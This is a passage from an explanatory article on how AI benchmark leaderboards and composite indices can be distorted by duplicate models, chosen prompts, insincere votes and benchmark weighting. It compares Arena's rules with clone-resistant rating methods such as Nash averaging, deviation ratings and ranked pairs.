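Fleisig and colleagues also tested two attacks that don't add any models. One adds prompts that suit the target, such as prompts in a language it handles unusually well. Each vote can be honest, but the mix of prompts no longer reflects what ordinary users ask. The other uses insincere votes. These include votes on battles that don't involve the target, because a rival's score depends on how its own opponents do.

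| Attack | Largest gain in places |
|---|---|
| Copies of another model | 15 |
| Favourable prompts | 15 |
| Insincere votes | 15–20, depending on the method |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | 45 |

The attacks with prompts and votes added up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the data. The gain of 45 places is unusual, since only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under the combined attack. The easiest models to move were generally those just below a cluster of models with similar scores, as in the simulations by Hays and colleagues.

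The number of added votes or copies needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so an attack that takes 10,000 votes in this dataset would take about 500,000 there. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are more vulnerable to such attacks.

Ordinary changes to the list of models also affect the rankings somewhat. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from the data, other models moved by up to four places relative to one another. They also tried removing the same number of battles at random, which showed that having less data explained some of these shifts but not all.

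### Defences against these attacks

Fleisig and colleagues propose a different defence for each attack. They recommend countering added copies by limiting how many similar models someone can submit at once, or by changing how the fit weights the votes. Their weights come from a variant of the Borda count in which first place is worth 1 point, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3. Wins by weak models then count for less, which limits how much weak copies can affect the leaders.

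The new weights cut the largest gain from copies to 8 places, down from 15, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The ranking is therefore still not invariant to copies, and the new weights also change it when nobody is attacking it.

An evaluator can counter favourable prompts by sorting prompts into groups and giving each group a fixed weight, as a benchmark does with its subjects. This works only if the groups are based on the trait the attacker uses to choose prompts. Fleisig and colleagues gained up to 14 places by choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content rather than by language.

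They suggest countering insincere votes with verified accounts, checks for voters whose choices always help the same model, and limits on how many battles a user can view without voting. An attacker who spreads the votes over many people would still be hard to detect.

Arena already filters votes in several ways, according to its changelog. Since July 2025 it has limited how many votes it keeps on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

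### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can be fragile even when nobody copies a model or cheats. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) was enough.

The top two models were versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores. Removing two votes moved the second-placed version into first place. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, and a Bradley–Terry fit lowers a model's score heavily for such losses.

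| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people) | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (people) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts voted on 80 carefully written questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its leader may just have a larger margin.

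This fragility doesn't violate an invariance requirement, because a genuine vote is evidence, and removing evidence can legitimately change the result. If one model leads another by 5,001 votes to 4,999, removing three of the leader's wins reverses the order, and no reasonable voting rule could prevent this. The two models are practically tied, which a list with a single winner hides. In the rock-paper-scissors example, by contrast, the copy changes the ranking no matter how many votes the evaluator collects.

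The removals are also worst cases. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that removing votes at random hardly changes the overall ranking. But reversing three well-chosen votes also changed the leader in the Chatbot Arena data.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which counts a change in ranking only if the confidence interval of the model that moves up lies entirely above that of the model it displaces. Such a change required altering about 13 times as many votes on average. Several of the seven datasets still failed this test when up to 5% of the votes could be altered.

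### Asking makers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a procedure called You-Rank-We-Rank to remove the benefit of extra lottery tickets. Each maker submits a ranking of its own models. The leaderboard fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual, then lowers some of them so that no model scores higher than one its maker ranked above it. If $\hat{R}_k$ is the fitted score of model $k$, the corrected score of model $j$ is

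$$\check{R}_j = \min\{\hat{R}_k : k = j \text{ or the maker ranks } k \text{ above } j\}.$$

The procedure works even if the leaderboard's operators don't know which models are copies. The maker of the two identical Aya entries, for example, would have had to rank them without knowing which one would score higher by chance.

| Maker's order | Entry with fitted score 1052 | Entry with fitted score 1069 | Better corrected score |
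|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring entry first | 1052 | 1052 | 1052 |
| Higher-scoring entry first | 1052 | 1069 | 1069 |

The maker would guess right half the time, so the better corrected score would average 1060.5, the same as for a single entry chosen at random from the two. Without the correction, the maker would always get 1069.

The new-competitor effect remains, so the protection is only approximate. Hays and colleagues prove that a maker can gain at most $O(1/\sqrt{s})$ by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, where $s$ is the number of votes per pair. They measure the gain as the chance of topping each leaderboard, weighted by how much the maker values it. Quadrupling the votes per pair would halve this bound.

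The theorem applies to long lists of models and doesn't specify the constant, so we can't use it to estimate how large the gain might be with, say, 30 votes per pair. In the simulations based on Arena's scores, the average gain from copies was close to zero, but a few models rose by up to about two places, mostly on leaderboards with few votes.

If makers rank their models correctly, the procedure also improves accuracy, because their rankings add information the votes lack. The largest error in any model's score can't increase. In the simulations, the corrected ranking was closer to the true one on all six leaderboards.

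The correction can help even when makers rank models imperfectly. Hays and colleagues added errors to the makers' rankings and counted the swaps of neighbouring models needed to restore the true order. The corrected ranking stayed more accurate than the ordinary one in most settings. The advantage disappeared only when the number of swaps was about as large as the number of models.

A maker may have a reason to misreport its ranking, though. Suppose its best model is closed and its second-best has open weights. If the closed model scores low by chance, that score also limits the score of the open model, which might otherwise have led the list of open models. The maker could prevent this by ranking the open model first.

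Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard. A maker that enters each model once then does best by ranking its models honestly, but two models can appear in different orders on different leaderboards. Another version of the correction ignores the maker's ranking for any two models whose confidence intervals don't overlap. With enough votes, this version gives the right order even if makers submit false rankings.

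The procedure has a more serious weakness on a leaderboard that accepts new models continuously. A maker could enter a copy, wait for its score, then enter another copy and rank it above the first, repeating this until one scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

You-Rank-We-Rank also doesn't stop anyone from adding copies of another maker's model, because it corrects scores only within each maker's own list and its guarantee assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right. The weights proposed by Procaccia and colleagues address the distortion that copies cause when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but they don't address luck. A leaderboard would need protection against both. Deviation ratings, covered in the next section, also address the distortion.

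### Arena's current rules

Arena doesn't use You-Rank-We-Rank or weights for similar models. It computes its leaderboards with LMArena's open-source program *Arena-Rank*, which fits a Bradley–Terry model. Arena extends this model with terms for answer style and, in some battles, for the answers' position on the screen.

Since July 2025, the fit has given less weight to battles between models that appear often. Arena's policy says that this keeps the scores unbiased however often it shows each model, but that claim doesn't cover changes to the list of models. If the weights make every pair of models count equally, the fit ranks models by their average win rate, as in the game with two pairs of scissors.

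Arena now shows uncertainty in two columns. The raw rank orders the models by score, without ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places that a model's confidence interval allows:

$$\text{best} = 1 + \text{number of models whose interval lies entirely above this model's},$$

$$\text{worst} = 1 + \text{number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end}.$$

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The two Aya entries would count as tied under this rule, since their intervals overlap. The spread addresses much of the criticism about noise if readers look at it and not just at the raw rank. But a copy that scores high by chance still benefits, because its whole interval moves up with its score.

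Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* contains the current listing policy. The main rules that affect copies are:

| Subject | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Which models qualify | First-party foundation models that are generally available to the public worldwide, or will be within two weeks |
| Votes before listing | At least 1,000, and typically more |
| Private testing | Makers may test several variants under anonymous names, as far as capacity allows |
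| Results of private tests | Arena shares them with the maker, who may withdraw a model during testing |
| Models tested before release | The score counts as preliminary until the model has enough new votes |
| Public models | Once testing begins, the maker can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score |

The word "first-party" is a recent addition that doesn't appear in the April 30, 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Adding it should make copies of someone else's model harder to list, although a lightly retrained version of an open model may be difficult to classify.

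Arena introduced the preliminary label in September 2025. In its earlier reply to Singh and colleagues, it had promised to use such a label until a model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the maker had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The current rule covers every model tested anonymously, but doesn't specify how many new votes a model needs to lose the label. It also sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require makers to publish the scores of those they abandon.

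According to its changelog, Arena still counts battles against unlisted models, such as retired ones, when it fits the scores, because these battles contain information about the models that remain. This prevents a sudden reordering when Arena retires a model, but a copy could keep affecting other models' scores after Arena stops listing it.

Arena openly lists some variants of the same model as separate entries. In July 2026 it added claude-opus-5-high and claude-opus-5-max, two reasoning levels of one model, to several leaderboards. It has also listed an image model separately for different hosting services because their set-ups differed. These entries are useful to people choosing a setting or a service, and their performance may differ.

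Each entry takes up a place, though. If both levels of Claude Opus 5 score above a rival, the rival's raw rank is one place lower than it would be with a single entry, even if no score has changed. A leaderboard could avoid this by showing every entry but counting each model only once when assigning ranks.

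## Rating methods built to ignore copies

In the game with two pairs of scissors, the copy raised rock's score because the Bradley–Terry fit gave each pair full weight as an opponent. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed as an alternative to Elo, derives each opponent's weight from the results, so a copy and its original split the weight the original would have alone.

### Nash averaging step by step

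The method first converts win rates into log-odds. If model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, then

$$A_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}},$$

so a win rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 10% becomes −2.2.

Nash averaging uses a game in which two players each choose a mix of models, meaning a probability for every model on the list. Each player draws one model from their mix, and the first player receives the log-odds of their model beating the other's. The second player loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mix. There is always an equilibrium in which both players use the same mix, and no model's average log-odds against this mix are above zero. If there are several equilibria, Nash averaging picks the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the probability most evenly.

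A model's rating is its average log-odds against the chosen mix. If $w_j$ is the probability of model $j$ in the mix, the rating is

$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, w_j.$$

Every model in the mix gets a rating of 0, and no model gets more.

With one rock, one paper and one pair of scissors, each has a weight of 1/3 and all three ratings are 0. The next table adds the second pair of scissors. Its columns give the log-odds against each opponent, with the opponent's weight in brackets.

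| Model | Rock (1/3) | Paper (1/3) | Scissors (1/6) | Copy of scissors (1/6) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Paper | 2.2 | 0 | −2.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| Scissors (each pair) | −2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all four opponents had a weight of 1/4, rock would get 0.55 and paper −0.55.

The same argument works for any list. Every model does equally well against the copy and the original, so only their combined weight can affect a rating. An equilibrium of the old game therefore remains an equilibrium if part of the original's weight moves to the copy. Conversely, adding the copy's weight back to the original turns any equilibrium of the new game into an equilibrium of the old one. If the old game had only one equilibrium, all the ratings stay the same.

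If one model beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that model, and every other model's rating depends only on its battles against the leader. If a model has 30 votes against the leader, its rating has a standard error of more than 60 Elo points, however many votes it has against other opponents.

Near-copies can also cause large jumps in ratings. Suppose X beats Y in 82% of battles, Y beats Z in 82%, and X beats Z in 50.5%. X beats both, so it gets 0, while Z gets −0.02 and Y gets −1.5. Now add a near-copy of Z that is identical except that it beats X in 50.5% of battles. X beats Y, Y beats the near-copy, and the near-copy beats X, so all three get 0. Y rises from last place to a tie for first, a gain of about 260 Elo points, although none of its own results changed.

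Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump in this way. They prove a weaker kind of continuity, in which a mix that is unbeatable according to slightly wrong data is almost unbeatable in reality.

### Models against tasks

For an ordinary score matrix, one player chooses a mix of models to make the score high, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to make it low. A model's rating is its average score, weighted by the second player's mix of tasks.

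In the earlier game with three prompts, the generalist scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and the specialist scored 0, 0 and 1. The equilibrium gives the first two prompts a combined weight of 0.53 and the third a weight of 0.47. Both models then score 0.47, so they tie. Copies of the third prompt would split its weight, so adding them would leave the tie unchanged.

The first two prompts are unrelated, but they count as copies here because each model scores the same on both. This method needs no embedding to judge similarity. But the task weights then depend on which models are listed, so adding a model can change how the others rank.

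The guarantee also fails in some cases with several equilibria. Suppose we add a steady model that scores 0.6 on every prompt. Many task mixes are now equilibria, and the one with the greatest entropy gives every listed prompt the same weight. The ratings are then plain means, with the same sensitivity to copies:

| Model | Rating, no copies | Rating, one copy of the third prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 0.600 | 0.600 |
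| Generalist | 0.567 | 0.450 |
| Specialist | 0.333 | 0.500 |

Balduzzi and colleagues state their invariance theorem without this exception. They prove that copying doesn't create essentially new equilibria, but they don't prove that the entropy rule still selects the same one. The exception requires exact ties, which are unlikely when scores are finely measured but common when each item is scored only as right or wrong.

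Right-or-wrong items also cause a more serious problem. If every model fails some item, the task player puts all its weight on such items, and every model gets a rating of 0.

Real benchmarks show milder forms of this. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. The equilibrium used only four of the games, and four programs tied for first place. After they added a human and a player that moves at random, the equilibrium again used four games, but only one was from the original four. On AgentBench, Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on household chores. GPT-4 came first on every one of the eight tasks except web shopping, so it only tied with GPT-3.5-turbo overall.

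In their Atari test with 20 players, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the human tied with the best programs. They concluded that the collection contains too many games that suit programs. Their conclusion is plausible, but a method that focuses on the hardest games will tend to favour any player with unusual strengths.

### Prompts, kings and rebels

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) turns an arena battle between two models into a game for three players. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model. A judge compares the models' answers, and the king receives a payoff between −1 and 1 depending on how strongly the judge prefers the king's model.

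The rebel's payoff is the negative of the king's, except that it is −1 whenever both choose the same model. The prompt player's payoff is larger when the judge's preference is stronger, whichever model the judge favours. A prompt that every model fails equally therefore gives this player a payoff of zero. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain by switching to it from the equilibrium, and this amount is never above zero.

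The game is no longer zero-sum, and maximum entropy is much less reliable for choosing an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues show this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, each gets −12. Liu and colleagues then give each driver a second, identical option to go straight.

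| Equilibrium | Entropy with one "straight" option | Entropy with two |
|---|---|---|
| Each driver swerves with probability 11/12 | 0.83 bits | 0.994 bits |
| One driver swerves and the other goes straight | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The copy changes which equilibrium has the greatest entropy. In the first equilibrium, swerving and going straight are equally good for both drivers. In the second, the driver who swerves would score 11 points lower by going straight, so the ratings change completely.

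Liu and colleagues therefore replace ordinary entropy with a measure that treats options as copies if they always give their player the same payoff. Their method starts with each player choosing evenly among the distinct options, then follows the equilibrium as the players respond more and more strongly to payoffs. This makes the ratings invariant to exact copies again, but hard to explain. In the experiment below, they found 128 mixed equilibria, each with different ratings, so the choice of equilibrium needs justifying. They argue that the one their method selects is the least risky for players who don't know which equilibrium the others have in mind.

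### Adversarial prompts on ArenaHard

The experiment used the 500 ArenaHard prompts and 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of answers eight times, four times in each order, for a total of about 544,000 judgments. Without added prompts, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first in both. The paper warns that a judge may prefer its own answers, so its top rank is weak evidence of quality.

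Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The model had fallen well down the Elo ranking with 250 copies, but was still first in the equilibrium ranking with 500. In a second version of the method, which lets the players coordinate their choices, it tied for first with two other models. When the researchers used ordinary entropy instead, the copies affected the rankings. The judge's bias doesn't undermine this comparison, because every method used the same judgments.

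Another test created near-copies by adding random noise of up to 0.01 to the payoffs, and the rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts. This is encouraging, but payoffs range from −1 to 1, and rewording a prompt could easily change them by more than 0.01.

A simulation in the same paper suggests how the choice of rating could influence developers. Models specialised in the skills that the prompts overrepresented when each new model had to top the Elo ranking, but improved more broadly when each had to top the equilibrium ranking instead.

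### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid the entropy problem by choosing the ratings directly. They start from a joint plan $\sigma$, which gives a probability to every combination of the players' choices. If $u_p(a)$ is player $p$'s payoff from combination $a$, the player's expected gain from always choosing option $b$ while the others follow the plan is

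$$g_p(b) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_p(b, a_{-p}) \;-\; \sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_p(a),$$

where $a_{-p}$ stands for the other players' choices. The plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if none of these gains is positive.

Many plans usually qualify. The method finds those that make the largest gain as small as possible, fixes that gain, then minimises the largest of the remaining gains, and so on. The final gains are the ratings. They are unique even if several plans produce them, and standard linear programming software can calculate them.

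A copied option has the same gain as the original, so it adds no new condition. Probability can now be split between the original and the copy, but this doesn't allow any new combination of gains. The minimisation therefore gives the same result, even when there are several equilibria. In the game with the steady model, the generalist and the specialist both get a deviation rating 0.13 below the steady model's, however many copies of the third prompt there are.

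Marris and colleagues applied the method to results from August 2024 on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks for language models. They again used two model players and a task player that earns more when the models' scores differ more. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B tied for first place. Each had its own strength, with Claude, for example, good at writing code and Gemini at summarising.

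The paper defends the tie by arguing that separating models with different strengths requires further assumptions. That is right if nobody knows how important each task is. But a company that mainly needs code can rank the four models by giving coding more weight, and a four-way tie is of little use to it. The method does let readers break each rating down by task, which helps explain the tie.

### Voting rules that resist copies

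In voting theory, Nicolaus Tideman addressed this problem in 1987 with a requirement called independence of clones. In a benchmark where tasks act as voters, a group of models are clones if no other model ranks between them on any task. Removing one clone must not change whether a model from the group wins or, if none does, which other model wins.

This definition covers near-copies as well as exact ones. B's two weaker siblings in the earlier example count as clones of B because, on every task, A ranks either above all three or below all three.

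Tideman also proposed a rule that meets the requirement, called ranked pairs. It compares every pair of models by majority and sorts the results by margin. Starting with the largest margin, it accepts each result unless this would create a circle with those already accepted. Suppose 11 tasks rank three models as follows:

| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
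| 3 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 8 tasks to 3, B beats C by 8 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 5. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results and rejects the third, which gives the order A, B, C. C's developer then adds a related model, C-small, that ranks just below C on every task.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A 13, B 11, C 9 | C 20, B 19, A 18, C-small 9 |
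| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | A, B, C, C-small |

The sibling completely reverses the Borda order of the original models but doesn't affect their order under ranked pairs.

Independence of clones is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it covers a new model only if no other model ranks between it and the original on any task. On a crowded leaderboard, noise alone could separate even identical models. The two identical Aya entries on Arena, for example, had four other models between them.

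Lanctot and colleagues compared nine voting rules and listed three as resistant to clones: ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries. They favour maximal lotteries, which, like Nash averaging, finds the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, but with majority margins instead of log-odds as payoffs. All nine rules ranked GPT-4 alone in first place on AgentBench, where Nash averaging had produced a tie.

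These rules protect against copied models but not copied tasks, because each copied task counts as an extra vote. Lanctot and colleagues intend this. A benchmark that needs protection against both could combine ranked pairs with fixed task weights.

### Accuracy with limited data

A rating method can be invariant to copies and still need a lot of data to rank agents correctly. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tests how quickly different methods find the right order. In each round, a method receives noisy scores for two agents on one task and updates its ranking of eight agents.

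The table gives each method's average error over 10,000 rounds, where 0 is perfect. The share of the true top three that the method missed has a weight of five-sevenths in the error, and the rest depends on pairs ranked in the wrong order. The first two columns use simulated data with 50 tasks, and the third uses results from 57 Atari games.

| Method | Tasks that mostly agree | Tasks that agree less | Atari |
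|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, fitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Ranked pairs | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0.043 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

(The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every round.)

Nash averaging does badly partly because of how the test defines the right answer. In the simulations, every task's ranking is a noisy version of one true order. For Atari, the true order is the one that disagrees least with the rankings on all the games. Nash averaging concentrates on a few hard tasks, so it isn't designed to estimate either order. This mismatch doesn't apply to ranked pairs, whose errors are close to Elo's and slightly smaller on Atari. These comparisons include no added copies, so they show how much accuracy is lost by using a method that resists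 copies, but not the benefit of using one when copies are present.

### Obstacles for public leaderboards

Arena, HELM's Capabilities leaderboard and MTEB all use other rules, as described earlier. An arena would need different data to use the three-player methods, because they require results for every model on every prompt, and an Arena voter compares only two models' answers. Marris and colleagues used LiveBench instead of Arena for this reason. Liu and colleagues used an AI judge to supply the missing results, and they expect difficulties beyond tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models.

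Ranked pairs and the two-player form of Nash averaging need only a win rate for each pair of models, which Arena could calculate from its existing votes. Ranked pairs is easier to explain and doesn't let one leader determine every other model's rating. But it produces an order without scores, so users couldn't see how far apart two models are. It also wouldn't remove the lottery-ticket effect, so an arena would still need something like You-Rank-We-Rank.

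## Composite indices and agent benchmarks put to the test

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number, so its makers choose units and weights both within each benchmark and between benchmarks.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine evaluations. Version 5.0, introduced in October 2026, gives each of four categories a weight of 25%. Version 5.0.1, released in November, only regraded one component. The last column of the table shows how many points a model gains on the 100-point index from one more fully correct item, calculated by dividing each weight by the number of items.

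| Category | Evaluation | Items | Weight | Points per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | 15% | – (Elo rating) |
| | AutomationBench-AA (work in business software) | 657 | 5% | 0.008 |
| | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
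| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers | 0.003 for accuracy |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

One CritPt problem has as much weight in the index as 75 questions in the accuracy component of AA-Omniscience. This is an intended effect of fixed weights, but the small tests contribute most of the noise. If a model always solves half of the CritPt problems and never solves the rest, the standard error of that component is 0.79 index points. The corresponding figure for AA-Omniscience accuracy is 0.09.

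The choice of the 40 CritPt problems also changed the component's influence. Artificial Analysis started with 70 problems and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Removing them preserves the seven models' order but widens the gaps between them, because a lead of $d$ problems is now a score difference of $d/40$ instead of $d/70$. At a weight of 10%, the hard subset therefore separates these models as much as the full set would at 17.5%.

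To see what dividing a category would do, we can use the scores of Mistral Large 4, which Raschka lists in an online gallery of model architectures. The model scores 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General, and its total is 26.0. Suppose Artificial Analysis divided one category into two equally weighted halves, then gave all five categories the same weight. If the old total is $T$ and the model's score in the divided category is $s$, the new total is

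$$T' = \frac{4T+s}{5}.$$

Dividing the Knowledge Work category in two would raise Mistral Large 4's total to 29.0, while dividing Science would lower it to 23.4. A rival with 26.5 in every category would stay at 26.5, so dividing Knowledge Work would reverse their order. Giving each half a weight of 12.5% would leave every total unchanged.

The category weights are editorial decisions, and Artificial Analysis has changed them three times since January 2026. Version 4.0 gave each of the four categories 25%. Version 4.1 gave agents 34% and General 18%, version 4.2 gave these two 30% each, and version 5.0 returned all four to 25%.

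Adding a similar benchmark raises the same problem. Suppose Artificial Analysis added a near-copy of FrontierCode to the Coding category. The effect would depend on where the copy's weight came from:

| Treatment of the near-copy | Combined weight of FrontierCode and the copy | Weight of Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No copy | 15% | 10% |
| The two share the old weight | 15% | 10% |
| Coding stays at 25%, in the ratio 15 : 15 : 10 | 18.75% | 6.25% |
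| The copy gets 15% and all weights shrink to add up to 100% | 26.1% | 8.7% |

In the third row, a model with 40% on FrontierCode and 20% on Terminal-Bench would gain 0.75 index points.

The index may already contain some overlap of this kind. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science have different tasks, but both require an agent to work through a command line, and they use the same scaffold. Together they make up 25% of the index. Because they belong to different categories, the equal category weights don't limit their combined influence.

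AA-Briefcase is the only component whose score depends on other models. AI judges compare pairs of submissions on analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis also converts each model's pass rate on a checklist into results of artificial head-to-head matches. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges turns all this into an Elo rating, which enters the index as

$$\frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000},$$

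with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A gain of 100 Elo points is thus worth 0.75 index points. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would be worth 1.5, so the chosen range acts as a second weight.

Artificial Analysis freezes this number when it adds a model, so later additions can't reorder the models already listed. But the number depends on the judgments available that day, so two identical models added months apart could get different scores.

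In September 2026 Artificial Analysis changed how it fits the ratings and reported that the order on AA-Briefcase stayed largely the same. But a weighted average depends on the gaps between models' ratings, so changing those gaps can reorder the totals even when no two models swap places on AA-Briefcase.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, faces a different problem, because few models have results on all the benchmarks in its index, the ECI. Some benchmarks are so easy for current models that developers no longer run them, while others are too hard for older models. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which adapts item response theory, a family of statistical models for comparing students who took different exams.

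Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

This is the Elo curve with a benchmark as the opponent. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and 25%. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

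Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty in the ECI's formula leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The ECI is therefore an interval scale in Stevens's sense, with an arbitrary zero and unit. Epoch sets both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

New evidence about either anchor changes every other model's score. If new results shrink the estimated distance between the two anchors by 10% and nothing else changes, a model at 170 moves to 172.2, because its distance from GPT-5 is now larger relative to the distance between the anchors. The order of the models stays the same.

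### Whether overlapping benchmarks count twice

Inverting the curve turns each benchmark score $s$ into an estimate of the model's capability:

$$\hat{C}_{m,b} = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If we treat the difficulties and slopes as known, the ECI is roughly a weighted mean of these estimates. Epoch gives each benchmark a noise level $\sigma_b$, which is the standard deviation of scores around the curve at 50%. From this we can work out the approximate weights:

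$$w_{m,b} = \frac{\alpha_b^2\,\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would have almost seven times the weight of WeirdML for a model that scores about 50% on both. A benchmark also loses weight as it gets too easy for a model. At an expected score of 95%, its weight is about a fifth of what it is at 50%.

These weights don't correct for overlap between benchmarks. The fit treats each score as separate evidence about capability, so an exact copy of a benchmark counts twice. Suppose a model has four equally weighted scores, three implying an ECI of 150 and one implying 142. Its ECI is then about 148. Adding a copy of the fourth benchmark lowers the ECI to 146.8 and reduces the uncertainty by about 11%, although the copy provides no new evidence.

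Dividing a benchmark in half is less harmful. If a benchmark's noise came only from its limited number of items, each half would have twice the variance and therefore half the weight, so the total would hardly change. But $\sigma_b$ also includes models' particular strengths, such as being unusually good at visual puzzles. Both halves share that part of the noise, so it counts twice.

Epoch's list contains several related pairs, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and CL-bench and CL-bench Life. If a model has results on both versions of FrontierMath, Epoch includes only the newer version in the fit. It states no such rule for the other pairs.

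Giving one benchmark extra weight may have little practical effect, since most benchmarks rank models in a fairly similar order. When Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. But Epoch points out that these correlations are high partly because the data mix models released years apart. Overlap between benchmarks could therefore matter more among current models.

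### Other models and best scores in the ECI

Adding models can also change the ECI. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when its own data stay the same. For example, if new results show that a benchmark is harder than it seemed, the estimates rise for models tested on it and stay roughly the same for most others, so adding one model can reverse the order of two others.

Such a change would be a fault under mean win rate, but here it can be a correction. When two models took different tests, other models' results are the only evidence in the data about which test was harder. The change is harder to justify as a correction when both models took the same tests, because new data can then reorder them only by changing how much each test counts.

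Rescaling a benchmark's scores does change the fit, because the fitted curve must run from 0 to 1. Epoch therefore subtracts the score expected from guessing and corrects for known errors in a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so the highest possible score was 57%, and Epoch converts a score of 40% to 70% (40/57).

Epoch also uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But each extra setting gives a model another chance at a lucky score, as each extra copy does on an arena. With five equally good settings and a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Models tested in more settings therefore get a small advantage.

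### SWE-bench and its largest repository

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. Each item pairs a GitHub issue with the project's code before the fix, and the model passes if all the item's tests succeed after its change. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 items that engineers selected in 2024 to exclude faulty ones.

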